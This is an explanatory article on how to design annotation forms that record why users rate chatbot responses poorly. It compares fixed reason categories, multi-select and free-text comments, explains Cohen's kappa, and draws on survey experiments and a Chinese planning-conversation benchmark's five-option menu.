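# Recording why a chatbot response disappointed: fixed reason categories and free text

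## What annotators are asked, and how agreement is measured

Developers and researchers often ask people, called annotators, to rate a chatbot's responses one at a time. A low rating doesn't show what went wrong, so many also ask for a dissatisfaction reason, which is the stated cause of a low rating given to one response. Annotators may have to choose the reason from a fixed list (closed categories), write it in their own words (free text), or do both. The format determines what can be counted afterwards and whether unforeseen complaints are recorded.

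### One response, four records

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a three-day trip to Lisbon that costs no more than 600 euros in total. The assistant returns a day-by-day plan with a hotel, restaurants and museums but no prices, and the user rates the response two out of five. Four common forms would each record this case differently.

| Form | What the annotator does | What ends up in the data |
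|---|---|---|
| Single choice | Picks the primary reason | "Fails the request" |
| Multi-select | Ticks every reason that applies | "Insufficient detail" and "fails the request" |
| Free text | Writes the reason | "I said 600 euros. How do I know whether this fits?" |
| Category with a comment | Picks a reason and explains it | "Fails the request", with the note "no prices, so I can't check my budget" |

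The single-choice record doesn't show that the complaint was about money. An analyst who sees "fails the request" cannot tell this user from one who asked for Lisbon and got Porto. The user could also have picked "insufficient detail", and then the obvious fix would be longer plans, which might still ignore budgets. Multi-select keeps both labels but doesn't show whether the user had two complaints or one that fits both labels. An unticked box can also mean either "no" or "did not read that far". *Questionnaires in clinical trials*, a guide to form design, mentions the alternative of asking a separate yes-or-no question for each option. Free text records the actual complaint, but nobody can tally it as it stands. A category with a comment provides both a label to count and the complaint itself, as long as the annotator writes the comment.

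The Lisbon trip is invented, but a similar case appears in real data. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, used ratings that Chinese-speaking users gave to their own planning conversations, with a single-choice menu of five reasons for low scores. One user gave a response a 2 and chose "failure to satisfy the requirement". A language model asked to predict the rating gave it a 3 and chose "insufficient detail", explaining that the response lacked a budget, prices and a concrete itinerary. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model found a real weakness but missed the user's main complaint. They may be right, but the form gave the user no way to say which requirement was unmet. If it was the budget, the user and the model identified the same problem but chose different categories for it.

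### Defects, dissatisfaction and who reports them

The missing prices are a defect that anyone who reads the request and the plan can find. Whether the user is dissatisfied, and why, is a separate matter. A user who knows Lisbon well might price the plan from memory and not mind the omission. Another might give the same plan a two because it has too many museums.

Annotators can be satisfied with a conversation in which the agent failed the customer's task. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared satisfaction ratings from a panel of three annotators with an automatic check of whether the agent had completed the task. The panel read 150 transcripts in which simulated customers dealt with airline and retail service agents. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations that the panel rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating did not help predict whether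 the agent had succeeded. The annotators read the conversations rather than taking part in them, and the customers were simulated, so the result does not show how real customers would have felt.

A label can come from the user who had the conversation (self-report) or from someone who only reads it (third-party annotation). A third-party annotator can check for defects, such as missing prices in a travel plan, and may well do it better than the user, who might not notice that a hotel does not exist. But the annotator can only infer from the conversation whether the user was dissatisfied.

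Research on emotion gives an idea of how well readers can infer inner experiences from those clues. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in their own posts, and had six outsiders label each post. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the outsiders' majority vote and the posters' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) report a similar gap for emotion recognition models trained on outsiders' labels, though the models were much better at telling pleasant from unpleasant feeling when the subject mattered personally to the speaker.

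*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) is closer to the chatbot case. Participants wrote to a human operator they believed was an automatic customer-service agent, and afterwards labelled their own emotions in their first conversation. Agreement with outside annotators was about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. Messages that participants marked as annoyed overlapped almost as much with those outsiders marked neutral (11.7%) as with those outsiders marked annoyed (15.4%). If researchers ask for reasons only where an outsider sees dissatisfaction, they will miss some complaints.

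The best comparison of users' ratings with those of outside annotators comes from Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*. Users asked their own questions of people playing a search assistant, then rated each turn from 0 to 4. Outside annotators in groups of three later rated dialogues, trying to take the user's point of view. Their median rating matched the user's exactly on 39% of turns. Chu and colleagues then examined 33 dialogues where the two ratings differed by at least two grades, and in 29 of them the user was less satisfied than the annotators. Eight of those users had found the answers too short and three too long. Two complained of slow replies and one of an aggressive tone. Another eight left no explanation.

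In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), however, the average rating of three annotators correlated at 0.76 with users' own ratings of single responses. The eight users pursued preset goals with Amazon's Alexa, and short requests with a fixed goal probably leave annotators little to guess. The correlation fell to 0.36 when users and annotators instead rated the interaction so far, under a different scheme.

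Defining each grade by what the system did also reduces the guessing. The 40 annotators in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) used a five-point scale on which "dissatisfied" meant that the system understood the request but did nothing to satisfy it, and "normal" covered partial success. For one group of dialogues, they also had to explain the rating in writing. A second reader can check such grades, but they describe defects in the response, so the Lisbon plan would probably earn a "normal" however the user felt about it.

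### Two demands on a list, and what coding postpones

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* says that the options in a closed question should be exhaustive, so that they cover every reasonable answer, and mutually exclusive, so that no answer fits more than one option.

A residual option, usually "other", makes any list nominally exhaustive, but without a text box it records only that no listed category fit, not what was missing. Who fills in the form also matters. In the study by Labat and colleagues, participants sometimes chose "label not found" for their own emotions, while outside annotators never did. People who know what they felt can notice that the list lacks it, but annotators who are guessing may settle for the closest label, which makes the list look more complete than it is.

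Reason categories can fail to be mutually exclusive in two ways, which need different remedies. Two labels can overlap in meaning, so that one problem fits both, as the missing prices in the Lisbon plan fit both "insufficient detail" and "fails the request". A response can also have two separate problems, as the plan would if it had also put the hotel an hour outside the city. Letting annotators select several reasons handles separate problems, but when labels overlap it counts one complaint twice. Overlapping labels need a rule in the instructions, for example that ignoring a condition the user stated always counts as "fails the request", even if more detail would have fixed the problem. Such a rule works, but the share of each reason in the results then depends partly on the rule.

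When annotators write their reasons as free text, they don't have to choose a category, but a researcher has to assign categories to the reasons before anyone can count them. This step is known as coding. *Stress factors in veterinary medicine*, a survey of Austrian vets and veterinary students, describes a typical procedure. The researchers read all the answers, drew categories from them, and wrote a codebook with a definition, guidelines and sample quotations for each category. They merged similar categories, coded the whole set, and then reviewed the quotations in each category to correct mistakes. One answer could receive several codes. *Questionnaires in clinical trials* adds that the coder should not know which treatment a participant received. For chatbots, the equivalent is to hide which model wrote the response.

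Free text postpones categorisation. This is useful because the categories can be based on the complaints, and a later researcher with a different question can code the same text again. But the coder is a third party annotating the user's self-report. A coder who reads "How do I know whether this fits?" faces the same choice between the detail and request categories that the user would have faced, and usually cannot ask the user.

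Free text also takes more effort to write. *The semi-automatic classification of an open-ended question on panel survey motivation* recommends open questions where the range of possible answers is unknown, but warns that the extra thought can lead to more blanks and "don't know" answers. Pew Research Center describes a common compromise, which is to run a small open-ended pilot and build the closed list from the most frequent answers.

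### Cohen's kappa

Whether labels come from a form or from coding, the usual test is to give the same items to two people who work independently and see how often they agree. The raw share of matches flatters them, since two people who label at random will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed proportion of matches. Pe is the proportion expected by chance if each annotator used each label as often as they actually did, but chose independently of the other. The numerator, Po − Pe, is the improvement on chance, and the denominator, 1 − Pe, is the largest improvement possible. A negative kappa means the annotators agreed less often than expected by chance.

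Take an invented case in which annotators A and B each label the same 100 poor responses.

| | B: insufficient detail | B: fails the request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: insufficient detail | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A: fails the request | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

A and B match on 40 + 25 responses, so observed agreement (Po) is 0.65. A uses "insufficient detail" 60% of the time and B 55%, so by chance both would choose it on 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of the responses. For "fails the request", chance agreement is 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. Total chance agreement (Pe) is therefore 0.51, and kappa is 0.14 / 0.49, or about 0.29. Kappa is much lower than Po because A and B would agree on about half the responses by chance alone. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells* repeats a convention that counts agreement as substantial from a kappa of about 0.6.

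Agreement between annotators can be low. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators read two dialogues and judged which system the user would find more satisfying, with "about the same" as a third answer. They agreed 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.189.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one category dominates, as often happens with reasons. Suppose A and B each use "fails the request" for only five of the 100 responses, and only one of those responses is the same. They match on 92 responses, but chance would give 90.5, so kappa is only 0.16. In a more extreme medical example, *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports an item with 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.027. A low kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the table of counts.

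If someone merged the two labels into one, such as "inadequate response", to raise the 0.29, A and B would agree on all 100 responses. But Po and Pe would both be 1, so the formula would give zero divided by zero. The data would also no longer show whether a model writes too little or ignores what the user asked for.

Merging grades makes more sense on a longer scale, provided no one needs the distinctions that are lost. When Chu and colleagues reduced their five satisfaction grades to two, agreement among the outside annotators on single turns rose from −0.13 to 0.28, measured by a version of kappa for more than two people. Most of the gain came from combining "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", which the annotators could not distinguish consistently.

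### Reliability, validity and the uses of reasons

Kappa measures reliability, which is how consistently different annotators would give the same label. It does not measure validity, which is how well the label captures what it is meant to capture. A and B could agree perfectly on cases with missing prices by always labeling them "insufficient detail", but that label would not record that the user in Lisbon felt ignored.

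In a study by Chu and colleagues, three annotators first rated whole dialogues alone, with a kappa of −0.13. They then reconsidered their ratings, saw each other's, and met to discuss the remaining differences, which raised kappa to 0.96. Their exact agreement with the users' own ratings rose only from 33% to about 35%, because discussion had taught them a shared standard that differed from the users'. The panel in a study by Bodhwani and colleagues also agreed well, with an alpha of 0.79, but its ratings were useless as a sign of task success, though they might be valid as a record of how pleasant the conversations were to read.

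When users report their own reactions, researchers cannot compute ordinary inter-annotator agreement, because only one person had the conversation and no second annotator has equal access to what that person felt. Researchers can instead ask the same user again later, or ask for a comment and check whether it fits the category.

How much these issues matter depends on how the reasons will be used. Counting reasons requires categories that stay the same throughout. A comparison of two models can still be valid with a biased annotator, as long as the bias affects both models equally. Training data need more accurate labels, because each one teaches the model something about a particular response. Finding new kinds of failure requires little agreement at first, since one unexpected complaint may be enough, but annotators need a way to record it. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*,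 Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) asked 21 computer science researchers to think aloud while using a tool that writes personalised literature reviews. One author coded the causes of dissatisfaction in 1,044 judgments, and another checked 60 of them, with 90% agreement. This revealed nine common problems that the team's automatic measures had missed, including user profiles that generalised from a few papers to all of a researcher's work.

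## Survey experiments on open and closed questions

Survey researchers call questions with fixed lists of answers closed and those with free-text answers open, and they were already arguing about the two in the 1940s. To compare them, they randomly split respondents into groups, ask each group a different version of the same question and compare the answers. The groups are alike on average, so a large difference must come from the question. However, Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, warn that for opinions these split-sample experiments usually fail to show which version is better, because there is no outside record of what people think.

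### What people want in a job

In a 1979 experiment, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group, "What would you most prefer in a job?" They asked another group to pick what they most preferred from a card listing five options. Kalton and Schuman report the results in their review.

| Option on the card | Share choosing it from the card | Share of open answers in the nearest category |
|---|---|---|
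| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |

Only about 1% of the people who saw the card with the five categories gave an answer that was not on it, so their answers gave no sign that the list was incomplete. Yet nearly 60% of the answers to the open question fell outside those categories. Many people wanted to like their job or find it satisfying (17.0%), to have pleasant or enjoyable work (15.4%), or to have good working conditions (14.9%).

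People who wanted to enjoy their work had to choose something else from the card, and "a feeling of accomplishment" was probably the closest option. Consistent with this explanation, stimulating work, enjoyable work and job satisfaction add up to 53.7% of the open answers, close to the 59.1% who chose accomplishment from the card. But nobody answered both versions, so the experiment cannot show how each person would have answered the other one. If the explanation is right, the accomplishment figure combines people who wanted different things from their work.

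Respondents gave pay and job security about as often on the open question as on the closed one. Both are concrete, so people who care about them probably think of them unprompted and also recognise them in a list of answers. Similarly, when people report why they disliked a chatbot response, the count for "the link is broken" may change less between formats than the count for "unhelpful".

Schuman and Presser then tested whether the five options were just a poor list. They rebuilt the list from the open answers, while keeping the theoretical aims of the original question, and ran two more experiments. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the categories that both versions shared still received different shares of answers. Building chatbot categories from written comments will therefore probably improve coverage without making it complete.

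The question format also changed the apparent differences between groups. With the original card, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement, but the open answers showed no such difference. In the later experiments, people with more education were less likely to choose job security from the list, but the open answers showed no clear pattern.

None of this proves that the open answers were better. Schuman and Presser found indirect evidence that a well-constructed closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately. In a later book, quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, they wrote that their results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions".

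### How a list changes the answer

A list can remind people of things they would not have mentioned. Schuman and Presser asked what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list of answers, 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% gave an answer in that category when there was no list. *The Science of Asking Questions* (Schaeffer and Presser, 2003) summarises a similar result that Schuman and Jacqueline Scott reported in 1987. Many people chose the invention of the computer as an important social change when it was on a list, but few mentioned it in answer to an open question.

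Part of the explanation is that recognising something is easier than recalling it. A list also shows people what kind of answer the researcher has in mind. Someone asked about social change might think only of wars and laws until the list shows that an invention counts too. People answering an open question may also leave out what seems obvious. Martin (2006), in *Survey Questionnaire Construction*, notes that respondents tend not to report what they believe the interviewer already knows. A user who has just rated a travel plan two out of five might complain only about the museums, without mentioning that the plan did not follow the request.

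A reason missing from free text may still have mattered, and users may tick a reason they hadn't thought of until they saw the list. A menu that includes "factually wrong" could prompt a user to check the response again and find an error. That helps a developer looking for defects, but the error cannot explain a rating the user gave before noticing it.

Lists also restrict answers. In February 1977, Schuman and Presser asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, using an open question for some and a closed one for others. They had built the closed list from open answers to an earlier survey, as Pew Research Center recommends. Just as interviewing began, a long cold spell raised fears of an energy shortage. Martin reports that one in five people who got the open question named food and energy shortages. Only one person who got the closed question did, because shortages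 were not on the list.

A list built from last year's complaints could miss a new chatbot failure in the same way. If an update made an assistant start inventing hotel bookings, annotators would probably file these under the closest existing category, and that category's trend would be misleading.

In a passage quoted by the polling blog Mystery Pollster (2006), Schuman and Scott conclude from their experiments that researchers should give up on measuring preferences, or even their ranking, in absolute terms. They recommend describing changes over time and differences between social groups instead. For chatbots, this would mean asking whether one model draws more complaints about detail than another, without claiming that detail is users' main concern. The comparison works only if the list of reasons distorts both models' results equally. But the closed list hid a real change over time in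 1977, and in the job experiment the difference between men and women depended on whether the question was open or closed. Comparing two models is safest when both fail in ways that the list already covers.

Answers can nevertheless rank similarly in open and closed questions. In 2003, Reja, Manfreda, Hlebec and Vehovar published an experiment that asked web users to name the most important problem facing the internet, with an open question for one group and closed versions for two others. Silber, Zuell and Kuehnel (2020), in *What Can We Learn From Open Questions in Surveys?*, describe the rankings as similar across formats. Answers that appeared in both formats generally got higher percentages in the closed versions, while the open answers were much more varied. The open question also produced more blank and unusable answers. A team that only needs to know which complaint to fix first might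 therefore reach the same decision with either format, even though it should not trust the percentages.

Open questions can steer people too. For decades, pollsters have asked Americans to name the most important problem "facing this country today", and few people mention global warming or the environment. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (2011), Yeager, Larson and colleagues reworded the question and found more concern about both. Similarly, "What was wrong with this response?" invites a list of defects, while "Why did you give this rating?" leaves room for a user to say that the response was accurate but condescending.

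### What free text costs

Many people skip open questions. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* (2021) covers 92 open questions from more than 40 online surveys. On average, about 18% of respondents left them blank, compared with 1–2% for closed questions. The rate varied widely by question. Only 3% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic declined to say whom they wanted as their presidential candidate, but 52% skipped a question about "any other measures" that would reduce racial inequality. Some of those who skipped it may have had no other measures to suggest. When a comment box labelled "anything else?" is left blank, an analyst also cannot tell whether the user had nothing to add or did not make the effort to answer.

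The effort needed to answer mattered most. The median rate of blanks was three times as high for the most demanding questions as for the easiest, and people using phones or tablets skipped more than those at computers. Other studies found fewer blanks. Silber and colleagues report that only 7.6% of non-voters in a German election study gave no answer when interviewers asked them in person why they had not voted. It's easier to ignore a box on a screen than a person, and explaining your own behaviour takes less thought than proposing a policy.

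Open questions may also measure how well people express themselves. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, found that almost everyone answered the open questions in a set of American political surveys, and that the few who skipped one seemed uninterested in that particular question rather than unable to answer open questions. This suggests that less fluent people do answer, but their answers may still be shorter or vaguer. A German study in *The Use of Open-ended Questions in Surveys*, a journal issue edited by Neuert, Meitinger and colleagues (2021), found that the quality of open answers depended on respondents' education, age, gender, motivation and interest in the topic. If developers treat the most detailed complaints as the most serious, they may mainly serve users who write well.

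Vague answers are also hard to code. *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-Ended Survey Data* (Haaland, Roth and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who, when asked to explain a forecast, writes only that they used their knowledge of economics. Language models have made coding cheaper, but they do not fix vague answers, and the paper still recommends checking the models' coding against human coding. Another study in the issue edited by Neuert and colleagues found that human coders and machine-learning algorithms had trouble with the same answers.

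People may also invent a reason after the fact. Silber and colleagues tested this by comparing non-voters' stated reasons with their answers to related closed questions, such as how interested they were in politics. The two were related, which suggests that at least some of the reasons were genuine. The link was stronger among people interviewed after the election than among those who said beforehand that they did not intend to vote. Before the election, 30.4% of the people who gave a reason blamed self-serving parties and politicians, and 10.0% cited circumstances such as illness or lack of time. Afterwards, 10.5% blamed parties and politicians, and 26.5% cited circumstances. These were different groups of people, so the study does not show that anyone changed their reasons, but it does suggest that people explain what they have done more reliably than what they expect to do. If so, a user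 who has just read a disappointing response can explain the disappointment more reliably than one who is asked in general what would make a chatbot disappointing.

Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, ran an experiment to test whether people answering open questions mention what matters to them or just whatever comes to mind. Geer found that open answers did, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. This is good evidence for using free text to find out what bothers users, though it does not show that a single comment lists everything that bothered its writer. Geer also argues that closed questions came to dominate surveys because open answers were harder and more expensive to code, not because open answers had proved to be poor measures of opinion.

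Malte Luebker found that adding an optional comment box to a closed question can lead people to skip the question or abandon the survey. The experiment, also published in the issue edited by Neuert and colleagues, involved 22,306 visitors to a German salary comparison site. They saw the closed question alone, with a comment box beside it, or with the box on the next page. Placing the box beside the question led about 3.7 people to leave the closed question unanswered and 0.1 to abandon the survey for every meaningful comment. Placing it on the next page led to 0.2 abandoned surveys per comment. Luebker still considers comments worth collecting selectively. For a chatbot form, the results favour saving the category first and then asking for the comment on a separate screen.

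Researchers can also ask fewer respondents for comments. Singer and Couper (2017), in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, revive Schuman's 1966 proposal to ask a random subset of respondents to explain their closed answers. Because the subset is random, the explanations can represent the whole sample. A chatbot developer could ask a random one in 20 of the users who choose "fails the request" which request they mean, to estimate how often the request involved a budget.

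A survey can also let respondents extend the list. In *Wiki surveys*, Salganik describes a project in which New York City's government started with 25 ideas for making the city greener. Respondents repeatedly chose between two ideas and could add their own, which others voted on after the city approved them. Over about four months, 1,436 people added 464 ideas, and eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from participants. Annotators could propose new failure categories in the same way, but someone would have to merge duplicates and decide what to do with responses labelled before a category existed.

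### Option order and the residual option

The order of the options usually matters less than which options are on the list. In the studies that Kalton and Schuman review, people reading a list seem slightly more likely to choose the first option. When interviewers read the options aloud, respondents favoured the last one in some experiments, while order had little effect in others. In one set of experiments with four simple questions, being first added only about two percentage points, a borderline significant result. Effects this small matter mainly when two reasons are nearly tied. Showing the options in a different random order to each annotator spreads the advantage evenly, but makes a familiar menu slower to use.

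An "other" option does not fully make up for an answer missing from the list. The trade magazine Quirk's points out that the closed question in the 1977 experiment on national problems had an "other" option that let people specify an answer. They could have named the energy shortage, but most chose a listed problem.

Some people do choose "other" when no category fits. Martin reports that when the US census form asked about race before Hispanic origin, many Hispanic respondents could not find a race they identified with, so they ticked "other" and wrote in "Hispanic". People may choose "other" more readily for race than for national problems because they know their own identity well and find a wrong label unacceptable, whereas several national problems can seem important enough to choose. Dissatisfaction with a chatbot response is probably more like the national problems, since a disappointed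 user can usually find a listed complaint that is partly true. Free-text answers from a random subset of annotators would therefore test a list better than a count of "other" answers.

### Labelling forms and paid annotators

The form could matter less in paid annotation than in an opinion survey, because annotators have the text in front of them, receive definitions and do the same task many times. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the form still affects annotators' labels. They recruited 917 annotators in the United States, gave them definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each to one of five forms. All five groups labelled the same 3,000 tweets, with three people in each group labelling each tweet.

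| Form | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, select all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

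Kern and colleagues suspect that the select-all form is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks, but annotators applied both labels least often on this form, probably because they can leave a box unticked without considering it. Schaeffer and Presser describe a similar effect in surveys, where asking about each type of event separately seems to reduce omissions, partly because people spend more time on each item. But they warn that asking separately can inflate the count for small categories, so a form that produces more labels does not necessarily produce more accurate ones.

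The select-all result may not hold everywhere. Kern and colleagues cite an earlier study in which annotators found more offensive language with both labels on one screen (40.0%) than with two screens in either order (35.4% and 33.8%). In the new experiment, the other forms separated the labels and also required an answer to each, so it cannot show whether a single screen with a compulsory yes or no for every label would have solved the problem. It does show that a multi-select menu and a series of yes-or-no questions can give different counts for the same material, so researchers should not combine their results as if they came from one form.

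Order also affected the labels. Annotators who labelled all their tweets for offensive language in the first round applied that label more often than those who did so in the second. Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators may have been tired by the second round. If a form asks about seven possible failures in a fixed order, the last ones will probably get less attention.

The differences carried over into models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained a separate set of classifiers on the data from each form and tested them on tweets labelled with all five. For offensive language, classifiers trained on select-all data had the lowest balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets), at 0.772, compared with 0.792 to 0.802 for the others. The gap is small, but classifiers did no better when the test labels came from the same form as their training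 labels, so the form had not simply created a consistent convention that a model could learn. A developer who trains a model to predict dissatisfaction reasons should therefore choose the form before collecting the data, because a matching test set won't necessarily make up for a poor form.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* by having seven language models label the same tweets using 12 task designs. Repeated runs of the same model with the same design agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91, but the median fell to 0.76 when the design changed. The share of tweets that received a label also varied more between designs for the models (a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points) than between forms for the human annotators (roughly three). Replacing annotators with a model therefore does not remove the effect of the form, and measuring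 agreement between repeated runs of one design would not detect it.

When Reiter and colleagues added a field for a confidence score to the form, the models labelled 2.3 percentage points more tweets as offensive and 1.0 point fewer as hate speech. Asking people to explain a rating might likewise change the rating. Haaland and colleagues note that an open question on the same screen as a decision can make people deliberate more, which could affect their decision. If the question appears only after the user submits a rating, it can't affect that rating, but users who know that every low rating leads to a comment box may start giving higher ones.

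Survey respondents can leave a comment box blank, but annotators who must fill it to get paid may write something vague or have a language model write it. Haaland and colleagues describe blocking copy and paste as one countermeasure, and warn that tools for detecting AI-written text are often inaccurate and that some people use a model only to tidy up their own words.

### Opinions and responses on a screen

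Most of the survey experiments asked about attitudes, such as what people value in a job or which national problem worries them. An annotator can reread a chatbot response, and whether it includes prices does not depend on anyone's values. Kern and colleagues note that survey research suggests opinion questions are more sensitive to wording and order than factual ones. Question form should therefore matter less when annotators report missing prices than when users say which fault annoyed them most. The tweet experiment falls in between, because the text was on the screen but deciding what counts as hate speech takes judgement.

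People can misinterpret factual questions too. In a check on the 1966 sample census of England and Wales, one in six householders had given the wrong number of rooms in their home. According to Kalton and Schuman, the researchers blamed this mainly on people using their own idea of a room instead of the detailed census definition. Annotators who think they already know what "insufficient detail" means may likewise ignore a carefully written guideline.

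## A five-option menu for planning conversations

The five-reason menu behind the ratings that Wang and colleagues used is a particularly simple single-choice form. They work at Tsinghua University and Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery. In May 2026 they published PersTurnBench, a benchmark based on the data that estimates how satisfied particular users would be with other assistants' responses. Their paper includes the form and the prompts that used the answers, so readers can trace how a reason passes from the user's click to the evaluator.

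### The conversations

The benchmark data contain 1,833 Chinese conversations between 115 people and an AI assistant. The participants, many of them students, were native speakers who had used such assistants before. They earned about 8–10 yuan (a little over a dollar) per conversation. They planned recipes (402 conversations), gifts (531), trips (502) or how to learn a skill (398). Before each conversation they read a concrete task, then pursued it according to their real needs and preferences, adding requirements if they wished.

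The conversations come from a larger collection of 2,124 conversations by 146 people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares that collection with 1,856 conversations in which a language model played the user. The human participants talked to GPT models, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek V3 without knowing which, so their complaints concern assistants from around early 2025. The assistant started with only a basic description of the scenario, without the user's profile or specific task, so it had no information about a budget unless the user mentioned it.

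Participants rarely complained during the conversation. GPT-4o, which the researchers used to classify the conversations, found negative or mixed feedback on the assistant's responses in only 3% of conversations and no feedback in 72%. For most low scores, the form is therefore probably the only record of what went wrong.

### The form

After each conversation, participants reviewed the assistant's responses, 4.4 on average. They marked whether each response contained a hallucination (made-up information) and gave it a satisfaction score.

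| Score | Wording on the scale |
|---|---|
| 1 | Very dissatisfied, not helpful |
| 2 | Dissatisfied, not sufficient for decision making |
| 3 | Neutral, some inspiration but insufficient detail |
| 4 | Satisfied, helpful but still improvable |
| 5 | Very satisfied, no obvious better response |

If the score was 3 or less, participants also had to choose the primary reason for their dissatisfaction from these options:

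- insufficient detail
- insufficient diversity
- failure to satisfy the requirement
- unusable in practice
- other

Raters could choose only one of the five options and could not add a comment. They rated 8,060 responses, with an average score of 4.23, and gave 1,261 of them (16%) a 3 or lower.

This design has several advantages. The average participant rated 70 responses and had to explain only 11 of those ratings, with one click each. Everyone used the same labels for all four kinds of task. Each reason belongs to one score for one response, so researchers can compare reasons with scores or paste both into a prompt without coding. The menu also adds no privacy risk, because a label cannot contain a name or phone number. Wang and colleagues scanned the conversations, which can contain such details, and found only public or invented contact information, such as hotel contact details. They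 warn that the scan does not rule out other personal information.

However, the menu saves less effort than it seems to. Participants in the larger collection spent an average of two to three hours on the study, and writing 11 short comments would not have added much. At one comment a minute, a researcher could have coded all 1,261 in about 21 hours.

Waiting until the end also avoided interrupting the conversation, but users then judged early responses knowing what came later. A user who got the missing prices by asking in the next message might forgive the first plan or resent having had to ask.

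Participants never saw the menu for responses they scored 4, even though the scale describes those responses as improvable. The published average and the number of low scores imply that at least 1,100 responses got a 4, and perhaps as many as 3,700. The data may therefore contain more responses with a shortcoming but no recorded reason than responses with a reason. Each participant filled in about 16 of these questionnaires, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn that giving a 4 instead of a 3 avoided further questions about a response. They may have given some borderline responses a 4 for that reason, though the published results don't test this.

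### Hard cases for the five options

Wang and colleagues don't publish definitions of the options or a rule for choosing between them. These invented cases show how much users must therefore decide for themselves.

| Response | Options that fit | What the label would not show |
|---|---|---|
| A Lisbon plan for someone with 600 euros has no prices | Insufficient detail, failure to satisfy the requirement, unusable in practice | That the problem is money |
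| A list of gift ideas consists of five different mugs | Insufficient diversity, failure to satisfy the requirement | Whether the user dislikes mugs or wanted more choice |
| A dinner menu for a guest with a nut allergy includes walnut sauce | Failure to satisfy the requirement, unusable in practice | That following the plan could hurt someone |
| A language course takes three hours a day, but the user works full time | Unusable in practice, failure to satisfy the requirement | Whether the user had mentioned the job |
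| A travel plan sends the user to a restaurant that does not exist | Unusable in practice, other | Whether this error caused the low score |
| A user who wanted one hotel gets a long comparison of ten | Failure to satisfy the requirement, other | That the response was too long |

"Insufficient detail" can describe almost any omission, including one that makes a response useless. The user with 600 euros may want only a total at the bottom, while someone who gets a vague plan for an evening course may want every lesson described in full.

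"Failure to satisfy the requirement" is even broader. The Chinese label in the evaluator's prompts is 不满足需求, and 需求 can mean a need as well as a stated requirement. If participants saw the same label, they could have used it for nearly any disappointment. They had also read a task description that the assistant didn't have, so they could have chosen this label when a response missed a condition they never typed. A developer would want to separate those cases from ones where the response ignored a condition in the user's message, because only the latter are clearly failures to follow instructions.

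"Unusable in practice" describes the consequence of a fault, whereas the other named options describe the fault itself. A plan can be unusable because it lacks prices, ignores an allergy or includes a restaurant that doesn't exist. Still, the option captures problems that outside readers easily miss, such as a recipe plan that relies on a shop an hour away from the user. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which examined conversations together with users' own notes on how they turned out, points out that a response can look plausible in isolation but be unusable because it misses the user's actual goal or contains claims the user cannot check.

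"Insufficient diversity" is the most specific of the four, and it suits gifts and recipes, where people often want to choose among several ideas. It works less well late in a conversation, when a user may want a single final itinerary. The menu has no option for a response that offers too many choices.

In the questionnaire from the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, users also rated the conversation as a whole. They scored detail, practical utility and diversity separately, each from 0 to 2, so they could mark a conversation down for both missing details and an unrealistic plan. The same format for each low-rated response would have taken three clicks instead of one, but users would not have had to choose between three of the menu's overlapping options.

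### Complaints with no option of their own

The menu lets users complain of too little detail but not of too much. Yet Wang and colleagues introduce their benchmark by noting that a concise recommendation may please a user who prefers direct answers and disappoint one who expects detailed steps. The assistants' responses were also long. In the larger collection they averaged about 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 37 for the users' messages, and responses about travel averaged 1,500.

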